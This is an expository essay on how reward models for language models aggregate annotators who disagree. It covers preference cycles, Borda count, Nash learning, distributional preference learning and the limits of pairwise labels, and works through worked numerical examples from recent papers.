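In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare every pair of four AI-generated designs, on 80 prompts for each of nine criteria. The majority preferences formed a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. In samples of the same size from other datasets, the rate was 6% for people judging the quality of AI images, 11% for people ranking sushi and 15% for people rating films. Random rankings would give 21%.

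No single designer's answers contain a cycle, so all of these cycles come from combining different designers' answers. The designers kept comparing until their ranking was settled, which may have discouraged contradictions. About 47% of the pairs split three to two, so one changed vote would have reversed the majority. Some of the cycles would probably disappear with more designers.

Zhu and colleagues take the low rates as evidence that the designers share a weak common ranking. They also say the rates rule out factions with different tastes, but that claim is too strong. If three designers share one ranking and the other two hold the exact opposite, the three win every majority vote and no cycle can occur. Cycles reveal only some kinds of disagreement, such as the rotating one between accuracy, warmth and brevity.

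*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that individual AI judges comparing long written answers contradicted themselves in a cycle at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These are older models, and the rates measure contradictions within a single judge, not disagreement between people. These measurements are all far below the near-certainty in the theorem, which concerns a large number of responses, not three or four.

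### What a forced fit gets wrong

A developer can still train a reward model on preferences that no reward can represent. The fitting procedure returns the scores with the lowest total penalty, and its output does not show that the fit is poor. The last column of the first table gives the result for the two pooled groups, with equal amounts of data on every pair. Each predicted share is wrong by about five percentage points, and b scores higher than a although the annotators split evenly between them. A language model trained hard to maximize these scores would produce b almost every time.

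With more labels, the model would only estimate the same wrong scores more precisely. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as a lack of statistical consistency. A statistically consistent method is guaranteed to approach the true preference as data accumulates. The paper defines "true human preference" as the preferences expressed in the annotators' data, and states that this is not a preference all humans share. A method can therefore fail to learn even what these particular annotators prefer.

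The five-point errors come from the Bradley–Terry formula. They are not preference noise, since every label in the example could be sincere and carefully considered. A developer who sees only that the reward model disagrees with many labels could easily blame the annotators.

### Preference models without a single reward

One remedy is to predict the share for each pair without assuming a reward. A language model can do this by reading both responses together, but it must process every pair separately, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses.

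Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid that cost with what they call a general preference model. It gives each response a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the log-odds for a pair from the two lists. In the simplest version each response has two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds of a over b are

x(a)·y(b) − y(a)·x(b).

Swapping a and b reverses the formula's sign. This property, called antisymmetry, ensures that the shares preferring a over b and b over a add up to 100%. If y equals 1 for every response, the formula reduces to x(a) − x(b), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

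Each response's two numbers define an arrow from the centre of a circle. Response A beats response B if B's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's. Three responses whose arrows are a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle. If each arrow has a length of about 0.89, every majority is two-thirds, as among the annotators who care about accuracy, warmth and brevity. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can represent any set of pairwise shares if each response has enough numbers.

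In their tests, their model predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. They built the cycles from ratings in an existing dataset, so the test shows that the model can represent a cycle but doesn't show whether annotators produce them.

Preferences can also fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) shows that any set of pairwise preferences divides in exactly one way into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part. The test for a cyclic part is to add up the log-odds around a loop, from a to b, b to c, and c back to a. A single set of scores fits the three responses only if the total is zero. For the two pooled groups, the total is 0 + 2 − 1.05 = 0.95, so their preferences have a cyclic part even though their majorities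 form no cycle. For the annotators who each care about one dimension, the total is 3 × ln 2, or about 2.08, and the part that comes from scores is zero.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this division into a preference model because the general model cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. The two-number version can never do so, because the members of a cycle spread all the way around the circle and a response can beat only those in the half-turn ahead of it. Longer embeddings can represent some cases, but for any fixed length there is a cycle for which no such response fits. The paper therefore adds an ordinary reward gap, r(a) − r(b), to the cyclic term, so that a response everyone prefers can have a higher reward.

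The practical gains have been small. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, Huang and colleagues' combined model improved results by 1.23% with one small base model. On Chatbot Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that general preference models predicted unseen votes hardly any better than plain Bradley–Terry scores. Averaging over many prompts may hide cycles on single prompts. Even so, these results give developers little reason to expect that cyclic preferences account for much of what a reward model fails to capture.

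### Nash learning from human feedback

Predicting the share of people who prefer one response to another does not determine which response is best, so training a language model still needs an objective. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced, treats training as a game between two language models. Both answer the same prompt, and each scores higher the more likely people are to prefer its response. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can raise its score by changing its behaviour alone. In practice, developers also penalise drift from the original model, as in RLHF, but the results below leave out that penalty.

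Liu and colleagues prove that if one response beats every other by majority, the equilibrium of Nash learning is to give that response every time. A reward model can score a different response highest. In one of their examples, two annotators rank three responses a, b, c and three rank them c, a, b. Nash learning settles on c, which beats both a and b by three votes to two. A fitted reward model scores a highest. All five annotators prefer a to b, and a has a better average rank than c.

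If no response beats all the others, the equilibrium mixes at least three of them. For the cycle between accuracy, warmth and brevity, the language model gives each response a third of the time. Liu and colleagues regard this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, because a reward-based method without a penalty would settle on a single response.

However, it preserves them only when there is no overall winner. On the car-free question, 70% prefer A, so the equilibrium is always A, and the annotator who depends on a car does not benefit from the change of method. The mixture also does not match the distribution of preferences in the population. Suppose 40% of annotators care only about accuracy, 20% only about warmth and 40% only about brevity. Then 80% prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. The equilibrium gives a and b 20% of the time each and c 60% of the time,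 although a and c are the first choice of equally many people. A distributionally pluralistic model would give a 40% of the time, b 20% and c 40%.

### Noise when shares are the target

If the aim is to estimate what share of a population prefers each response, labels on the car-free question can disagree without any of them being wrong. Noise is then the difference between the share among the labels and the share in the population. With ten labels and a true share of 70%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, so a split of six to four or eight to two would not be surprising.

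Cycles can also be noise in this sense, so developers have to decide which ones to keep. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a method for cleaning preference data that corrects or down-weights labels when they create cycles that contradict a reward model trained on human-checked labels. A reward model with one score per response can't match every label in a cycle, so the method favours removing real cycles along with accidental ones. A general preference model, by contrast, can fit an accidental cycle as easily as a real one.

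Asking more people about the same three pairs would help to distinguish a real cycle from one that arose by chance, because only a real cycle should persist as the panel grows. This takes many labels. Suppose the population has a true cycle with a two-thirds majority on each pair. With five new annotators for each pair, all three majorities will match the population's only 49% of the time, compared with 88% for 25 annotators per pair.

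A larger panel does not remove mistakes that many people make. If a tenth of the population misread response A's exemptions and choose B for that reason, B's share of the vote will include their votes no matter how many annotators the developer hires.

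## What a single reward model learns from people who disagree

A reward model gives each response one score even when the annotators disagree, so fitting it combines their preferences by some rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that this rule is Borda count, a voting method. Their result applies whether people disagree because their values differ or because some of them made mistakes.

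### Hidden context

Hidden context is anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of response a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. For a given z, the annotator picks the response with the higher value, or tosses a coin if the values are equal. Apart from ties, labels on the same pair differ only because z varies, so the share of labels that favour a over b is the probability that u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z).

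The hidden context may be the annotator's identity, since developers usually pool labels anonymously. It may be the criterion, as in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which combines judgements of which response is more helpful with judgements of which is less harmful. It may also be a circumstance that affects the annotator, such as the day of the week, or a passing error. If z adds a new, independent and normally distributed error to the value of each response, the formula becomes Thurstone's model.

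On the car-free question, the hidden context z covers one annotator's misreading, another's indecision and a third's dependence on a car. In each case u(B, z) is higher than u(A, z), and the notation doesn't distinguish between them. Theorems about hidden context therefore hold for any mixture of noise and heterogeneity, but they can't be used to identify which labels are mistakes. They also don't require a true reward r*. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead compare the learned scores with each response's average value over all hidden contexts.

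### Why the scores follow Borda count

A response's Borda count is its average win rate against the other responses. The theorem is that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses by Borda count. The result requires unlimited labels, with equally many on every pair, and a model that can give each response any score independently of the others.

The proof follows from how the model is fitted. Raising a response's score raises its predicted share of wins against every opponent, and the total penalty is lowest when each response's predicted share, averaged over opponents, equals its actual average. When the two groups from the previous section were pooled, response a won 50% of comparisons with b and 74% of those with c, an average of 62%. The best fit predicted 45% and 79%, which also average 62%. For b, the actual and predicted averages are both 69%. The fitted model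 gets every average right even though it is wrong about every pair. Since a higher score always goes with a higher predicted average, the scores must rank the responses in the same order as their actual averages.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this matching of averages back to Zermelo's work on tournaments, which assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was correct. The ranking result still holds when that assumption fails. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves it again without the regularisation term used in the original proof. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend it to direct preference optimisation: the higher a response's Borda count, the more the method raises its probability relative to the original model.

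The condition on scores matters more in practice. A real reward model computes every score from the same parameters, so it can't adjust one response's score without affecting others. Borda count respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks a above b if everyone prefers a to b. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses this property to show that a reward fitted to a crowd's labels keeps the order of any pair on which all hidden contexts agree. But Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that unanimity can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The fitted reward may then get the order of a unanimous pair wrong in order to match many other comparisons better. The theorem therefore describes the ideal case, and a real model may do worse.

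### Strength of preference

Borda count uses only the order in which each person ranks the responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else.

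Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of value from seeing information about the grant, and the other 20%, who are low-income, gain 10. The average gain is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so including the information is better on average. Yet 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, and the fitted reward for including it is lower by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A language model trained on this reward would mention the grant less often. If the low-income students gained only 3 units, the average would be −0.2, but the labels would be the same.

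No other algorithm can solve this problem from comparisons alone. The proof uses two populations in which everyone values one response at 0. In the first, half the people value the other response at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. The labels split evenly in both populations, so any algorithm must return the same ranking for both, and that ranking is wrong for at least one of them. Shirali and colleagues prove a similar result for annotators whose choices are partly random, as long as the labels are anonymous.

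Some randomness in individual choices does help reveal how strong preferences are. If the students in the example chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values, 27% of the labels from high-income students would favour the information, because they care little either way. The share of all labels favouring it would rise from 20% to about 42%. Inconsistent choices are therefore evidence that a preference is weak, and a developer who removed them as noise would lose that evidence. Randomness reveals much less about the strength of strong preferences. Cutting the gain of low-income students from 10 to 5 would reduce the average gain from 1.2 to 0.2 but lower the share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

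Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average value a training method can lose in this way. Each user in their model values responses between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a factor k, so users with a high k choose more consistently. With one label per user, every method has some population for which the best achievable average is at least about k/2 times what the method delivers. At k = 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons, and the worst-case ratio is at least 2.5. For Borda count, the worst-case ratio is at least about k when k is large, while Nash learning comes close to the minimum of k/2. These worst cases do not predict the loss for an ordinary population, but they show that more consistent annotators would not solve the problem, because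 their labels show which response they prefer and almost nothing about how much they prefer it.

Whether a reward model should maximise average value is a separate question. Averaging value requires treating a unit of it as the same for every person, which no set of choices can establish. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, which may be a reasonable aim for a public chatbot. Critics object that Borda count rewards blandness. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third group slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest Borda count, by a tiny margin. They win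 50.3% of their comparisons, while long and short summaries each win 49.8%.

### How other responses change the ranking

In the grant example, the reward model sides with the majority, but a reward model can also contradict both the majority and the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this in another example, with three responses and three groups of people.

| Response | Value to 60% | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Average share of wins |
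|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

Response a wins 60% of the labels against b and 60% against c. Response b loses to a but wins 90% of the labels against c, which gives b the highest average share of wins. The learned reward therefore ranks b first, although a majority prefers a and a's average value is more than twice b's.

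Without c in the data, a would rank first. If a developer treats labels that contradict the reward model as noise, the 60% who chose a over b look mistaken when c is included, and the 40% who chose b look mistaken when it is left out, even though nobody's preference between a and b has changed.

The fitted reward also depends on how often each response appears in the data. When developers draw both responses in a pair independently from some distribution, the fitted reward follows a Borda count weighted by that distribution. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equal groups in which raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. This small change is enough because the preference between those two is almost even, at 50.2% to 49.8%. More labels would not prevent the reversal, since the example already assumes infinite data.

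Language models make this problem more likely because they often produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the dataset in the table also held two paraphrases of a, and everyone valued them exactly as much as a. Response a would then win 55% of its comparisons and b 52.5%, so a would return to first place. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, but the developer still has to choose how to measure resemblance.

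Replacing each pair's labels with the majority label before fitting also changes the voting rule. The reward then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, which is the Copeland rule. In the table, a would come first with two wins. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers do this, discarding the vote shares as noise. Using majority labels would not help the low-income students, who are outvoted under either rule.

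Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. The 60% who like a best prefer b to c. If more than a sixth of them falsely labelled c as better than b, b's average would drop below 60% and a would win. Those labels would misstate what the annotators prefer, but not because of mistakes or indecision.

### When disagreement acts as harmless noise

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the learned ranking matches average value under certain conditions. A response's deviation is its value in a particular hidden context minus its average value. These deviations must be independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response. The difference between two deviations must also be able to fall arbitrarily close to zero on either side, a technical requirement that normal and uniform distributions meet.

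Suppose response a has a higher average value than response b. Against any third response, a and b have the same distribution of deviations, so a wins at least as often as b does. When the two are compared directly, the difference between their deviations is equally likely to favour either one, so response a, with its higher average, wins more than half the time. Response a therefore has the higher Borda count.

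Under this condition, a developer can treat disagreement as noise and still get the right order, even if the deviations are large and don't follow the logistic curve. The gaps between scores may still be wrong, as with randomly swapped labels.

Differences in values usually violate the condition. Information about the Pell Grant has an average value of 1.2, so its deviations are −2.2 for high-income students and 8.8 for low-income students. The response without the information is worth 0 to everyone, so its deviations are all 0 and the two responses have different distributions of deviations. Independence also fails when someone deviates from the average in the same direction on many responses, as the annotator who depends on a car does.

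The condition concerns the pattern of deviations, not their source, so it does not separate error from disagreement. Differences in taste would not distort the ranking if they were as random as misclicks. A misreading that many people share can distort it, because the misreading affects one response and not the others. The condition is also not strictly necessary. An annotator who values every response 2 units more than average has perfectly correlated deviations, but the extra 2 units cancel in every comparison.

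Pairwise labels can sometimes refute the condition, for example by violating strong stochastic transitivity, but they can't confirm it. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves this for values that follow a joint normal distribution. With three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same pairwise shares. For instance, if all the averages are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are.

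They show that asking annotators to pick the best of three responses supplies the missing information. Suppose the values of A and a near-copy of A are strongly correlated, the value of B is unrelated to both, and annotators split evenly on every pair. When annotators see all three, about half will pick B and about a quarter will pick each version of A. If the three values were independent and equally spread, a third would pick each response.

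### Distributional preference learning

A developer who suspects hidden context can fit a model that gives each response a spread of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, which they call categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread is meant to represent variation across hidden contexts. It does not represent uncertainty from having too little data, so it should remain however many labels the developer collects.

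To summarise a dataset, they borrow r² from regression. It is the variance of the mean scores across responses, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response. If both variances equal 1, r² is 0.5. An r² near 1 means that the responses explain most of the variation in scores, and a low r² means that hidden context explains much of it.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is known: whether answers were compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. Models could infer the criterion from the prompt, because the harmlessness data consisted mostly of prompts written to provoke harmful answers. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, then trained models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also tested standard reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak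 prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Labels used for training | r², mean and standard deviation | r², categorical | Standard model scores the harmful answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% |

In both versions r² was lowest for the combined data, so the method detected a conflict that nobody had recorded in the labels. The level of r² is harder to interpret. The same helpfulness labels gave 0.89 in one version and 0.63 in the other. A dataset of very similar responses would also have a low r², because their mean scores would hardly vary. Since hidden context includes passing errors, careless annotators could lower r² just as conflicting criteria can. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original human labels only 63% of the time when it applied the same criterion,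 so the single-criterion data probably contained plenty of error.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then made the reward more cautious by scoring each response on the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises responses that annotators disagree about. With the categorical version, this cut the rate of preferring the harmful answer from 32.1% to 13.4%. The standard model's rate was 25.1%. The cautious version judged helpfulness correctly 66.2% of the time, two points below the standard model.

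This caution suits harmful requests, where one criterion should act as a veto, but it would not help the students who need the grant. The information is worth −1 to most customers, so its lowest scores are below the 0 of the response that leaves it out, and a cautious reward would still favor omitting it. Using the mean score would not help either. In a model with normal distributions, a response that only 20% of people prefer to the alternative must have the lower mean, even if its true average value is higher.

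Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that choices alone can't determine the spreads, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A spread of 2 therefore has no fixed meaning, although r² is unaffected because the doubling cancels in the ratio. They add two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. The probabilities of passing the two thresholds determine both the mean and the standard deviation. On four datasets with divided preferences, this improved on the other methods they tested. But the extra labels came from existing reward models and AI judges, so the scale reflects their standards and not necessarily the annotators'.

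Correlated values do affect r², because the formula for distributional preference learning treats the two responses' scores as independent even though the same annotator judges both. If annotators differ in how generously they value all responses, the true spread of each response's value is wider, but the labels don't change, so the model can't detect it. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without the assumption of independent normal scores, standard estimation methods can't recover from anonymous labels how much reward gaps vary between types of user. They propose pairing each label with another from the same person, which is a modest addition to the data. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that repeated labels on the same pair can also help separate lasting disagreement from passing error.

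## Why pairwise labels cannot separate error from disagreement

Suppose a developer hires so many annotators that the share of labels favouring response A on the car-free question is known exactly, and it is 70%. Mistakes could explain the other 30%, and so could real differences in preference. Let p be the share of people who prefer A, and let e be the flip rate, the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the person's preference. Labels for A come from people who prefer A and record it correctly, and from people who prefer B and slip. The share of labels for A is therefore

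q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

This is one equation with two unknowns. Rearranging it gives 2q − 1 = (2p − 1)(1 − 2e), so errors multiply A's true lead by 1 − 2e. The 40-point lead in the labels could come from a true lead of 100 points shrunk to 40% of its size, a lead of 50 points shrunk to 80%, or a lead of 40 points with no errors.

| Explanation of the 70% | Prefer A (p) | Flip rate (e) | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers |
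|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only errors | 100% | 30% | 42% | 42% |
| Errors and disagreement | 75% | 10% | 42% | 18% |
| Only disagreement | 70% | 0% | 42% | 0% |

Suppose 70% of labels favor response A over response B. Let p be the share of people who really prefer A, and let the flip rate be the chance that a label records the opposite of the labeler's real preference. Any flip rate from 0% to 30% fits the data with a suitable p. Flip rates of 70% or more also fit, but then most people really prefer B. A developer can rule out these higher rates by assuming that people label correctly more often than not.

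In statistics, data identify a quantity if only one value of it is compatible with unlimited data. Anonymous labels identify the share of choices on each pair, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats as the target of learning, but they identify neither p nor e. The developer should discard the labels for B if all the disagreement is error, but every label for B is sincere if none of it is. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that any test that uses anonymous labels to choose between two such explanations will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

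### Asking the same people again

The developer can learn more by showing the same pair to the same people a second time. A person contradicts their first answer when exactly one of the two labels is flipped, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). This probability, shown in the last column of the table, differs in every row. If 18% of people contradict themselves, the flip rate must be 10%, and the equation for q then gives p = 75%. With 100 people, the observed contradiction rate would typically be within four or five points of the true rate, so even a small study could distinguish these three explanations.

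The calculation assumes that preferences are stable, that a person's two errors are independent, and that everyone is equally likely to err. Suppose instead that 40% of people firmly prefer A and the other 60% have no preference and pick at random. A again gets 70% of the labels, and 30% of people contradict themselves. The formulas give a flip rate of 18% and imply that 18% of people prefer B, although nobody does. The numbers would be the same if everyone preferred A but 60% of annotators picked at random without reading.

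A person's two answers aren't independent if they remember the first or make the same mistake twice. If 30% of annotators overlook the exemptions in response A on both occasions, nobody contradicts themselves, and the developer concludes that 30% prefer B. Repeating a question therefore shows how much of the disagreement persists, but not whether a persistent answer is correct or expresses a value. Measured rates of self-contradiction have the same limitation.

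*What Does Disagreement Mean?* derives a measure of persistence that does not assume everyone has the same flip rate. It uses τ, the variance across people of each person's probability of choosing A minus their probability of choosing B. The rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person contradicts themselves, equals τ/2. In the table, this gap is 0, 24 and 42 percentage points. For the population in which 60% pick at random, it is 12 points, because people who firmly prefer A differ persistently from people who have no preference.

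If undecided annotators choose at random when they must pick A or B, then a 70% share of labels for A could mean that anywhere from none to 60% of annotators are undecided. An "undecided" button would measure this share directly, provided that undecided annotators use it. It would not identify annotators who click without reading.

The paper tests this with simulated questions that call for a developer to remove errors, personalise the model, or ask for more information. The shares of anonymous labels were the same in all three cases, so a rule that used only those labels did little better than chance. Repeating questions identified persistent disagreement and offering an undecided option identified indecision, but only the two together reliably distinguished all three cases. Since the simulated annotators satisfied the paper's assumptions by design, the test confirms the mathematics but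 gives no evidence about real annotators.

A Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for undecided answers, so developers may want to drop them. In simulations, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) compared learning methods that used these answers with an ideal baseline that always received a decisive answer. The baseline did better only when indecision was most severe.

### Hidden groups of annotators

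Raheja and Pochhi state that groups of annotators cannot be identified from the pattern of shares across many pairs without asking anyone twice, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. They credit the proof to "Qin et al.", but their reference leads to *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024), whose result is narrower.

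In Chidambaram and colleagues' model, a response's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as accuracy and warmth, and each person has their own weights. Each person makes one comparison, but the number of people is unlimited. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the exact opposite. If one half prefers a response with 90% probability, the other half prefers it with 10% probability, so the labels for every pair split evenly. They would also split evenly if the weights were twice as large or all zero. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether the population is divided into two opposed camps or indifferent.

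This example depends on the groups being exactly opposed, and slightly less symmetrical groups may be detectable from the shares. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that anonymous pairs almost always identify a mixture of two groups if each group follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data cover at least five responses. Counting the unknowns shows why five is a plausible minimum. With five responses, each group has four free scores, and the relative size of the groups is a ninth unknown, while there are ten observed shares. With four responses, there are seven unknowns and only six shares.

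Raheja and Pochhi's claim that rankings are necessary is too strong. But the result for two groups requires exact shares, exactly two groups, and choices within each group that follow the logistic curve precisely. No developer can check that last condition without knowing who belongs to which group. If it is false, the method may mistake a departure from the curve for a second group.

### What choices among three responses add

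Asking each person to pick the best of three responses relaxes some of these requirements. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics showing that one such choice per person can identify the whole distribution of weights in the population. The theorem requires that the responses vary enough in every feature, that the weights not be too widely dispersed, and that the responses people see not depend on their preferences.

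Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 in one of the opposed camps and −2, 0 and 2 in the other. Under the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to three options, only 12% of people would favour the middle response most, compared with a third in an indifferent population.

In practice, learning from choices among three options instead of pairs improved accuracy modestly. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and trained a separate language model for each type their algorithm inferred. For the two opposites, the best models predicted choices with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy after learning from pairs, and 58.4% for both after learning from choices among three. Models trained on more data, with the true personality labels, reached 76.0% and 77.3%. A theorem that unlimited labels identify the types doesn't guarantee that an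 algorithm will find them from a limited number.

Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, study the same problem without assuming rewards. In one population, all six rankings of responses a, b and c are equally common. In a second, polarised population, half the people rank them a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a. Every pair splits evenly in both. But when people pick the best of the three, each response gets a third of the choices in the first population, while in the second a and c get half each and b gets none. The variance of a's rank is 0.67 in the first population and 1 in the second, so a developer who wants to measure how divisive a response is needs more than pairwise comparisons.

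Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that, for any k, two populations can make the same choices from every set of up to k responses but differ on some larger set. Pairs are enough in special cases, such as when everyone judges the responses by their distance from a personal ideal on one shared scale. For responses about car-free streets, that scale might be the amount of road space left for cars.

One proposed survey design has people choose only the best response in each set and stores only the totals, which protects privacy. But a developer can't tell from those totals whether disagreement is stable. All six rankings of three responses could be equally common because the population is split into six equal groups with stable preferences, or because everyone answers at random. To find out which, the developer would still have to ask the same people again.

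Three responses can also be too few. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies mixtures of Plackett–Luce models, in which people rank responses by repeatedly choosing the best of those remaining. Adapting a result from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), it shows that rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses can fail to identify k groups, so two groups may require rankings of four. This doesn't contradict the theorem about choices among three, which gains information by assuming that the same weights on known features explain people's choices on every prompt.

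Li and colleagues illustrate the limit with two populations, each divided into equal halves:

- In one, half the people rank four responses A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C.
- In the other, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D.

Rankings of any three responses have the same distribution in both populations. The populations differ in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and a ranking of three responses can't show this because it leaves out one of the four. Rankings of all four responses would show the difference, but so would two ordinary pairwise labels from the same person, one on A and B and one on C and D.

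MoPLEx lengthens the rankings without asking people for more judgements. A language model writes extra responses, and the method places them below all the ones that people ranked. When Li and colleagues checked this assumption with trained ranking models, over 81% of the extra responses scored lower. Across two datasets, the method improved the accuracy of group assignment by an average of 43.7% over simpler models. However, the extra information comes from an assumption about how annotators would have ranked the added responses. Also, in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the "groups" are different criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, rather than different people.

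### Identities, ratings and reasons

Knowing which labels came from the same person shows a developer which choices go together, but not whether a person who often disagrees with the majority is careless or has different values. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) uses annotator identities to estimate a separate flip rate for each person, assuming every pair has one true order. Under that assumption, the annotator who depends on a car would get a high flip rate on transport questions and look unreliable. A model that allowed for groups could treat the same labels as a consistent preference.

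Knowing who gave each label can also replace some repeated questions. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of labels from the same person, usually about different prompts, to predict how likely two choices are to occur together. They then apply the model to two copies of the same question to estimate how much people's reward gaps vary. Nobody has to answer a question twice, so memory is not a problem, but the estimate depends on the model predicting accurately for a case it may never have seen.

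If the developer also knows each annotator's user type, pairwise labels can reveal average value, which anonymous comparisons can't. In the Pell Grant example, each panel might have four high-income students, who each lose 1 unit of value from the information, and one low-income student, who gains 10. If they all choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, panels unanimously favour the information about 403 times as often as they unanimously reject it. The natural logarithm of 403 is about 6, which is the five students' total gain, so their average gain is 1.2.

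Only about one panel in 190 would be unanimous, though. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any training objective of this general form that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every panel whose members disagree. The developer therefore discards disagreement even though all of it could reflect real differences in preference. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the labels but takes more resources.

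Ratings can be used to estimate average value more directly than pairwise labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to ratings by least squares converges to the average over all hidden contexts, because the mean minimizes squared error. But this gives the average value only if people use the scale in the same way. Zhang and colleagues describe one user who rates three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 and another who rates them 7, 8 and 9. Both rank the films identically, but the gap between best and worst is three times as large for the first user, so that user would have three times as much influence on the difference between the films' average ratings.

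Asking annotators for their reasons can expose mistakes they would repeat. If an annotator rejects response A because "it has no exemptions", the developer can check the response and see that it does have them. If the reason is "I can't get to work without a car", checking the response would not reveal a mistake of this kind.

| Extra data | What the developer can learn | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
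| Annotator identities | Which choices go together | Whether a consistent minority has different values or a shared misconception |
| Repeats of the same pair | How much disagreement persists | Whether a persistent answer is a preference or a repeated mistake |
| An "undecided" option | How many people have no firm choice | Whether they find the responses equal or can't compare them |
| Choices among three or more responses | How preferences vary in the population, given a model of choice | Whether the same people would answer the same way again |
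| Ratings | Average value, if people use the scale alike | Whether differences in ratings are errors |
| Stated reasons | Whether a choice rests on a factual mistake | Whether the stated reason is the real one |

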